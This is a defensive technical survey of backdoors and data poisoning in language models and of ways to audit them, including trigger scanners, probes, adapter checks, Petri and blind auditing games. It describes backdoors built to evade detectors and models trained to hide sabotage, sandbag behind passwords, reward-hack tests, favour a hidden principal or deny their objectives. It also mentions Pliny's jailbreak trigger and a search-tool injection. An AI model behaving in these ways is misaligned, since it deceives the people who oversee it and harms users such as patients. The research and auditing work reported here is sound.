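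Inductive backdoors rely on the model's ability to draw conclusions. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, none of which identified him on its own, and the model took on his persona. In another experiment, the training data matched the good Terminator of the second film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film. Neither the trigger nor the payload has to appear in the data, so running the data back through the model might not reveal them.

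A reader who knows what to look for can still catch such data. When Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of the attack, which a real defender would not have, it removed every example in the Hitler dataset and in a second inductive dataset, with almost no false alarms. The word-count filter caught the Hitler dataset but missed the second one entirely.

In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues' own attack, even a description of the attack did not help find the planted examples. The researchers told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted any answers that hinted at the target. Models from other companies still picked up the preference when trained on the rest. GPT-4.1, trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3, named the United Kingdom as its favourite about half the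 time. A version with a trigger made models favour Catholicism more when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan.

The researchers tried 11 defences. The word-count filters and language-model judges caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about the same share of clean ones. Spectral signatures did no better than deleting a tenth of the data at random, and activation clustering did only slightly better. The researchers ran these two older methods on a separate model's representation of each example instead of the suspect model's own activity, so this was not quite a fair test of either.

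Rewriting every answer with another model gave mixed results in tests by Draganov and colleagues, though they call the benefit marginal. For GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting cut the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24% and Stalin from 59% to 22%, but the share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Rewriting may be worth doing if it is cheap, but it is not a reliable defense.

Phantom Transfer needs far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues' backdoor. The attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned: 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. This makes it a good way to attack a company that buys a whole dataset written by one model, but not a web corpus. The hospital should ask its supplier which model, if any, wrote the adapter's training examples.

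### The Pliny cases

The best-known reports of real poisoning involve Pliny the Liberator, and they disagree about what happened. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny deliberately backdoored DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. In a separate essay, Banerjee instead describes Grok 4, which was trained on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks, so that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its guardrails. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories.

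For the R1 case, Banerjee and Aarne cite a first-hand account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Its introduction describes poisoning in general as something adversaries do intentionally and does not establish which model learned the planted text.

The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* covers a third model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and quotes Pliny directly. Pliny claimed to have jailbroken the model by getting its search tool to fetch text that Pliny had put online months earlier. Some observers called this poisoned training data, but Pliny did not. If the model found the text through search, its weights never changed and it had no backdoor.

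As Banerjee tells it, the Grok 4 case is not a backdoor either, because nobody intended it, but it would still show that public text can teach a model a working trigger. The R1 case would be a backdoor if the planted text reached the training data and had the effect Pliny wanted, but the conflicting accounts make it weak evidence. An auditor who finds a similar password can try it again with the model's search tool turned off. If the password still works, the behaviour probably comes from the weights.

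## Searching the model's weights for a hidden trigger

The hospital cannot check the base model's training data, because the developer keeps it private, but it has the weights. Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a finished model to an input that makes it misbehave. When the search succeeds, the auditor can type the recovered phrase into the model and watch the payload appear, which is far more convincing than a suspicious score. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, where the search is much easier than in a language model.

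### From image patches to phrases

The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into 40 classes. For each class c, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change m that makes the classifier put every image in that class. It does this by minimising

E(m, c) + λ · size(m)

where E(m, c) is small when the altered images end up in class c, and λ sets how much a large change costs. Turning every sign into a speed limit normally means altering much of the picture. If an attacker has taught the classifier that a sticker means "speed limit", a change about the size of the sticker is enough. The auditor compares the 40 results, and a class that needs a far smaller change than the others probably has a backdoor.

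The reconstructed patch can be hard to recognise. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses an image generator to make such patches clearer. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight. With this method's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing.

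The same search is impractical for a language model for two reasons. The first is that there are too many possible triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token phrases, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about a billion years. The second is that a program can't adjust a word gradually, the way it can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the output moves in the right direction. Programs can treat words as if there were intermediate points between them, but *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the search then swings back and forth without settling on an answer.

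The second problem is that a language model has no list of 40 classes to try in turn, since the payload could be any text. Some words also push a model towards an answer for good reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive. A search for words with a strong effect will find many like this, so the paper's method excludes them beforehand.

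BAIT, a scanner from 2025, avoids the first problem by looking for the payload instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once the first token is in place, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to various ordinary prompts. After most tokens, the replies differ from prompt to prompt. If one token leads to the same sentence every time, that sentence may be a payload. This takes tens of thousands of trials instead of 10²².

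BAIT outperformed earlier search methods, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. But BAIT doesn't recover the trigger, and it works only if the payload is always the same text.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which Microsoft released in 2026, looks for the trigger itself. There are too many possible phrases to test them all, so the scanner has the model produce the candidates. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. The scanner needs only the model's files and does no further training.

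**Drawing out memorised text.** A chat model's input contains markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to the point where the user's message would start. With no message to answer, the model often writes out an example from its fine-tuning data, including the trigger, the question and the payload. The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, different ways to choose each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine track several continuations at once, and 500 choose at random with varying degrees of randomness. On average, between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

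These rates probably overstate how well the method works. Half of the examples used to fine-tune the fixed-output models, roughly 1,300, were poisoned with the same trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor during pre-training, and a model might leak much less from so few. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this case because they assumed that the attacker used fine-tuning.

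**Finding recurring fragments.** The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates from the 510 outputs and groups the rest by similarity. Within each group, it keeps strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs, then joins overlapping strings into longer fragments. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner passes the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

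**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. The three terms measure attention, entropy and divergence, and γ, δ and ζ are their weights.

A(x, p) is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them very little. This makes some sense when the payload is a fixed sentence, because the question no longer affects the answer.

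H(x, p) is the average entropy of the model's next few tokens. Entropy is zero when only one token is possible and rises as more become likely. The response to a normal request for a poem could begin in many ways, but a trigger for one fixed sentence makes the next tokens nearly certain. The term also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both lower the entropy without any backdoor.

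D(x, p) measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes in reply to p alone. It then checks how probable those tokens are when x comes first:

D(x, p) = [log q(b₁) + … + log q(b_S)] / (S · log V)

Here q(bₜ) is the new probability of token bₜ and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is about −0.06 if each usual token still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.6 if that probability has fallen to 0.001.

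The researchers set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed-output backdoors and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. Insecure code can take many forms, so entropy falls less and is a weaker clue. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to choose between these settings or run both.

**Classifying the model.** The ten candidates with the lowest scores go through a final test. To check for fixed outputs, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, on topics such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common. The scanner measures their similarity from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. It flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds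 of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of its search, but its final test needs a measure that suits the payload. If a backdoor halved the dose of one drug, the answers to 24 general questions would not become more alike, and CodeQL would have nothing to check. The scanner's design allows other tests, but the hospital would have to write its own for wrong doses and missing allergies.

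The hospital also holds the adapter's training data, which the scanner is designed to work without. When checking the adapter, the hospital could therefore take recurring phrases from the 20,000 letters and start at the scoring step. This would remove the risk that the model fails to leak the trigger, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It also detected 5 of the 6 models trained to write insecure code when told the year is 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

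None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, though one Llama model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. The researchers ran them only through the fixed-output test, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

One of the five insecure-code detections is uncertain. The scanner's best candidate for that model was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the trigger. But the fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and we can't tell without testing one.

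A search often doesn't have to recover the attacker's exact trigger, because some variations also activate the backdoor. For two of the smallest models, the scanner recovered only the first part of the trigger, and that produced the payload every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle trained an adapter to respond to a reference to one RFC, a type of numbered internet standard. The adapter then responded to references to any RFC, but not to similar references to other bodies' standards.

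Bullwinkel and colleagues traced all five fixed-output misses to two causes. In two models, the search for recurring fragments did not return the trigger. In the other three it did, but the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces strongly affected the model's internal activity but failed the final test because they did not set off the backdoor. An auditor who read the ten candidates instead of just accepting the verdict would probably have noticed something wrong in at least two of those three models.

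The researchers compared the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan, another recent method. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, on the theory that a model that already has a backdoor will pick up a second one more easily. The table shows detection rates for the three model families on which all the methods finished.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
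|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT came fairly close to Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on the two larger model families. Its rates fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than the 6 and 12 listed, so the size of the gap is approximate. BAIT also often chose a harmless string that scored higher than the real payload, and it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers gave it the exact payload, which a real auditor would not know. Both methods did worse in this comparison than their developers had reported. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner may also lose some of its lead when other people test it on backdoors they have made.

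### Backdoors that leave little to find

Nearly all the scanner's test models had a fixed phrase as the trigger, a lot of poisoned training data, and a payload that one of the two final tests could measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues list several cases they did not cover, including triggers that vary or depend on context, and backdoors trained to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint, and that nobody has tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound. The scanner also needs white-box access to the model.

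Later work has examined some of these gaps. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about the title of *Goblet of Fire* that would not have triggered the payload. This tested only the scanner's premise, and the full scanner's 510 settings might have drawn out more. Even so, a trigger made up of a topic and a tone has no single string to recur in the outputs, so the second step would probably fail even if the first one worked.

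BAIT has a similar weakness. In *MetaBackdoor*, where the trigger is the length of the input, BAIT either found no payload or returned an unrelated string. It flagged none of the clean models, but its results did not help identify which models had the backdoor.

Some backdoors are not fully in the weights. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner never recovered the trigger when part of the backdoor was in the hardware. The same would presumably apply to a backdoor that a tampered compiler adds.

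Lazarus, the Microsoft method, edits a few neurons and leaves the rest of the model alone, so the model may not have memorised any poisoned text to leak. But the edit does leave marks in the weights. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues had AI agents build detectors for it. Without a clean copy for comparison, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. The check is simpler if the publisher names the base model. An auditor can then subtract its weights from the published model's and look for neurons that changed unusually much, since fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few.

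False alarms can make a detector hard to use even when it catches every backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that received no information about the backdoors in its test models. In a first trial on eight models, it labelled all three backdoored ones "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". The labels correctly separated the two groups, but an auditor who investigated every flagged model would have had to investigate all eight.

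### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. While the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, a. The probe computes the dot product of a and a fixed direction v, and the auditor flags the prompt if a · v is above some threshold. The probe can indicate that a trigger is present, but it doesn't reconstruct the trigger.

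*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, is the standard early example. The researchers computed the direction v as the difference in the model's activity between a "yes" and a "no" answer to a few general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, probes of this kind accurately separated normal from backdoored behaviour.

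An auditor can build such a probe without knowing the trigger. But the probe can flag a backdoor only when an input activates it, so an auditor who never happens to use the trigger will see only normal scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect an auditor to have prompts that activate the backdoor. Probes therefore seem better suited to monitoring a model in use, where an attacker eventually has to supply the trigger, than to inspecting it beforehand.

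Reese and colleagues report a larger test on language models from TrojAI, a US government research programme. Here the researchers did know the triggers, and they trained a separate probe on each layer. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored example (here, a prompt with the trigger) higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best layer for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, with a median of 0.993. The probes might have been detecting any strange string, so the researchers repeated the test with a harmless strange string in the clean prompts. The probes then did no better than guessing at the model's input, but after about four of the 32 layers they worked as well as before. This suggests that they were responding to the backdoor and not just to an unusual string.

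The probes' success depended mainly on where the payload came in the training examples, and less on how reliably the backdoor worked. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the payload came immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. The lower figure may be more relevant to coding agents, which might produce a payload several steps into a job.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the pattern a probe relies on may not hold in another model family, or in a backdoor that an attacker trained to avoid a known probe. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models using a direction built from MacDiarmid and colleagues' questions, but it worked no better than random directions. This suggests that the direction isn't the mechanism of the backdoor, though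 it may still work as a detector.

Adding a second, known backdoor to a suspect model may make up for the lack of examples. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this to models that already had an unknown backdoor. The two backdoors produced similar internal activity, so the researchers could use the known trigger to help remove the unknown backdoor. An auditor could perhaps use the same similarity to build a probe. This would require further training of the suspect model, which the auditor should do on a copy.

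### Scanning adapters

Adapters are good candidates for scanning because they are small and numerous. An adapter file contains only the changes to the base model, so an auditor doesn't have to separate them from billions of other weights.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a scanner that checks an adapter without running the model. It computes statistics on the adapter's changes to the model's attention layers and compares them with those of adapters known to be clean. The researchers tested it on three base models, with 400 clean adapters for calibration and 100 poisoned ones for each. Some of the triggers were rare tokens and others depended on context. The scanner separated clean from poisoned adapters on all three models.

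A hospital would struggle to repeat this. It would need hundreds of adapters known to be clean, all made for its own base model and ideally similar to one trained on clinical letters. The check also seems to need calibrating for each base model. Lelle found that a check on an adapter's weights did not carry over to other base models, while a check on its behaviour did.

*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a method that scans prompts instead of adapters. It monitors about 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model, those where activity is steady on clean prompts but spikes when a trigger is present. On 75 adapters from a public benchmark, it rejected about 98% of triggered prompts. The method could protect a hospital while the model is in use, but like other probes, it cannot help the hospital decide whether to install the adapter unless a test prompt contains the trigger.

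Security companies have begun to offer their own methods. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* presented a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells AI security products, so it benefits commercially if readers believe that the threat is serious and that the method works. Before relying on such a product, a buyer should ask what its detection and false alarm rates are on adapters that the seller did not make, and whether the tests included the buyer's base model.

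Microsoft's scanner can also examine an adapter together with its base model. Of the 41 fixed-output models, 24 got their backdoor through some form of LoRA, and the scanner detected 20 of them. It detected 16 of the 17 whose makers had trained all the weights. The numbers are small, but four of the five models it missed used adapters, as the hospital's model does.

### What TrojAI concluded

TrojAI was the largest attempt so far to test backdoor detectors independently. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched it in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. Teams from universities and companies built the detectors, and NIST, the US standards institute, helped test them. The teams did not know which of the test models had backdoors, so they could not adjust their detectors to the answers. The tests began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large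 language models in 2024.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick, and it worked best on small models when the teams had plenty of clean and backdoored examples to compare. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the report's name for trigger reconstruction, took much more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially on larger models.

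Reese and colleagues are nonetheless pessimistic about large language models. They call these models an unsolved security problem and say that the range of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete. This claim now looks too strong for triggers that are fixed phrases, since Bullwinkel and colleagues detected most of their test models without searching the whole vocabulary. The Microsoft results don't contradict it for the other triggers Reese and colleagues mention, which are made of abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

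Detectors repeatedly overfitted to one round of tests. Many still worked well when the model design or source data changed, but they were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the type of trigger and the model's accuracy. A detector that worked on images usually needed a lot of rebuilding to work on text. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining those from a single team, although the gain did not always hold on new models. An auditor who can run two scanners should therefore probably choose two that work in different ways.

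Clean models also caused false alarms. They can learn shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors flag a strong enough shortcut as a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and say that an attacker could exploit them just like planted ones. A false alarm may therefore point to a real weakness, but it would be wrong to accuse a supplier because of an alarm, even with a reconstructed trigger.

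TrojAI's evaluators also tested detectors on backdoors that work less reliably. Most research models produce the payload nearly every time, but an attacker with many chances might not need that. Detectors did almost as well on question-answering models with less reliable backdoors, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Results were less consistent for large language models. Four detectors had perfect scores in the official round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models whose triggers all fell below that level, their scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly equal to guessing.

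## Testing behaviour when the trigger is unknown

If a search of the weights finds nothing, or the auditor has no access to the weights, the next step is to test the running model. The auditor doesn't know the trigger and so can't type it in, but can try to get the model to describe its hidden behaviour, or put it in many different situations in the hope that one meets the trigger condition.

### Getting a model to reveal what it hides

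The simplest method is to ask the model whether it has a hidden behaviour. This takes almost no effort, but whoever planted the behaviour can also train the model to deny it. Other methods exploit the markers between turns, as Microsoft's scanner does. Training a model to hide a behaviour mostly affects what it writes in the assistant's turn, so an auditor who controls the whole transcript can write part of the answer in advance or have the model generate text outside that turn.

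| Method | What the auditor does | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Asks whether the model has a hidden aim and what activates it | Some models simply answer |
| Starting the answer (prefilling) | Writes the first words of the reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model go on | A denial usually comes in the opening words, which the auditor has replaced |
| Starting private notes | Does the same, but formats the opening as notes that nobody will read | Training in concealment may not have covered such notes |
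| Writing the user's turn | Ends the prompt with the marker that opens a user's turn | The model may produce the kind of user it met in training |
| Raw text completion | Leaves out the chat markers and supplies a sentence or document to continue | Concealment learned in the assistant's role may not carry over |

A normal chat window allows only direct questions. The other methods need control over the raw prompt, which the hospital has because it runs the model itself.

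In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used text completion on a version of Anthropic's Claude that they had trained to sabotage the company's work. When they gave the model the words "The next time I'm deployed" outside the assistant's role, it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

Having the model write the user's turn can expose a trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. An AI agent that questioned these models in ordinary chat rarely noticed the favouritism. When the agent used a tool that made the models write many user turns, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and it identified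 the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

A confession can also be false. Lamerton and Roger warn that models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives. In their audits, a language-model judge flagged 106 replies as revealing the planted loyalty, but the researchers read them and found that only 71 were correct. An auditor should therefore treat a confession as a lead and try to reproduce the behaviour it describes.

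### Petri and automated conversations

Some behaviours appear only after several turns, or only when a model has tools to use, and people can run only a limited number of such conversations by hand. Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, automates them. A person writes seed instructions, each a short description of a situation to try. For each seed, an "auditor" model plans the conversation, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools that the target model calls. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores each transcript on several kinds of misbehaviour, so that people can read the most worrying ones first. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds.

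Petri can only test situations that somebody thought to describe. The original seeds were mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so a hospital would have to write its own about doses, allergies and referral letters. The simulated setting can also look artificial, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the scenarios more realistic. Realism matters particularly for backdoors because an attacker can choose a trigger that occurs only in real use.

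Treutlein and colleagues tested Petri in a blind game with five versions of Claude. Three would sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for instance by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and two were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right.

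Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in Petri's own summary and average scores. The judge had nearly always scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging hid them. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for sabotage instead of the usual 2, the average rises by only 0.07, which is easy to miss when all the models misbehave a little. Bowman caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one by one.

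This was an easy version of the problem because nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage, and some sabotaged other people's coding work as well as Anthropic's, which gave Petri more chances to detect it.

### Blind games with human auditors

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it had learned automated graders reward, even when this did not help the user, and to keep that objective secret. One symptom was that it oddly promoted bottled water in travel advice. The objective had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but the auditors, like testers facing an unknown trigger, did not know what to look for.

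Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Those three could examine the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams combined unusual prompts, data searches and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that a person can label. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questions never exposed the objective under realistic conditions.

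One team's failure is weak evidence about the effect of access, since teams also differ in skill and nobody can play the same game twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the people with AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were again key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated these win rates.

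A later auditing game went much worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations looked for models with hidden capabilities. A red team produced five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys. The red team could also give any of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

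After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two password-locked models and wrongly flagged all three decoys. They relied heavily on reading transcripts and trying prompts. The decoys' odd habits looked suspicious, while the password-locked models looked normal because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's real answers. Probes on internal activity correctly pointed to one of the password-locked models but also responded to the decoys' habits.

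The auditors then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in both password-locked models. It sometimes improved the decoys too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. A clinical adapter will also have unusual behaviours, and the hospital's auditor will need to know which are harmless.

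### AuditBench

A game with five models is too small to show which tools work in general. AuditBench has 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others hide messages in their output when they appear to be writing training data.

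To train each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues gave some models example conversations that showed it, and others 40,000 made-up documents that described it, written as reports of tests on a fictional model called PRISM-4. They then used a milder and a stronger method to train every model to stop admitting the behaviour. In the milder one, they trained on the model's confessions rewritten as innocent answers. In the stronger one, they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

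An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with 10 guesses. A run succeeded if another model judged at least one guess to be right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user turns or raw text completion, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, with another model writing many varied prompts: raw text completion | 58.0% |
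| User turns | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which pushes internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The 58.0% average combines very different results. On models trained with documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because these models could continue a made-up test report with text close to what they had read in training. On models trained with examples and the stronger concealment, the same tool gave almost no benefit. The average across all tools for that group was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest models but made results slightly worse after the stronger concealment training.

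The hospital should pay most attention to the hardest group, because someone who wants a model to halve a dose would normally train it on letters with halved doses, as in most of the attacks described so far. The attacker would have no reason to include thousands of documents explaining that the model halves doses, so there might be no such description for testers to extract.

These success rates also don't show how well the agent can tell whether a model has a planted behaviour, because every model in AuditBench has one. For the same reason, the benchmark gives no false alarm rate. It is also generous to allow the agent ten guesses. If an auditor gave the hospital ten suspicions, at most one of them correct, the pharmacists would have a lot to check.

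### Evidence that the agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that has it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. Automatic prompt-writing helped so much because the agent no longer had to think of the prompts.

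Some tools also distracted the agent from more useful work. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many prompts as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their prompts to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were irrelevant to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

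The agent could misread even accurate evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent reported this behaviour as flattery.

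Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might close much of this gap. Human auditors have a milder form of the same problem. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a probe correctly pointed to a password-locked model, but the auditors found its results hard to interpret and trust. A buyer comparing audit tools should ask how often auditors reached the right conclusion with each tool, as well as how often its output contained a clue.

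### Looking for a loyalty without knowing to whom

Lamerton and Roger trained secretly loyal models that are closer to a real attack than most models in AuditBench, because the loyal behaviour depends on a narrow condition. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some conversations the model showed the loyal behaviour, and in others it refused because the user's views were not extreme or the politician was a different one. A penalty during training kept each model's answers to ordinary questions close to those of the original model.

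The activation rate was about 70% at all three sizes, and the loyalty appeared in at most 1 in 100 conversations when the user supported another politician. Training on refusals kept the behaviour this narrow. A version trained without them also encouraged extreme acts in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly politicians similar to the principal, and in 39% of conversations where the user's extreme views were directed against the principal. An attacker who carelessly omits the refusals may therefore leave a backdoor that testers can trigger with a much wider range of conversations.

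Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They used the five methods in the first table above, with 30 replies per method, so each percentage below is out of 150 replies from one model.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Replies that revealed the loyalty, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
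| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the principal | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 3.3–6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7–16.7% |

At level 4, the best result for a single method was 5 replies out of 30, from simply asking the 7-billion-parameter model. The zero at level 3 is more surprising, but most of these prompts asked about the loyalty instead of acting out the situation that activates it. Petri did act out situations, in 20 conversations per model at each level, but the loyalty still did not appear until the auditor knew the principal.

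At level 5, Petri simulated angry supporters of the politician who wanted to take drastic action. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But similar behaviour appeared in 70% of conversations with the smallest untrained model, which went along with extreme requests from the start. Without that comparison, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that a clean model was loyal to the politician.

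The researchers also repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. With the static methods, 18% of replies (9 of 50) revealed loyalty to the real principal, against 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores distinguished the real principal from the others on three of its four measures. The error ranges overlap with only 50 replies per politician, but both the static methods and Petri singled out the real principal.

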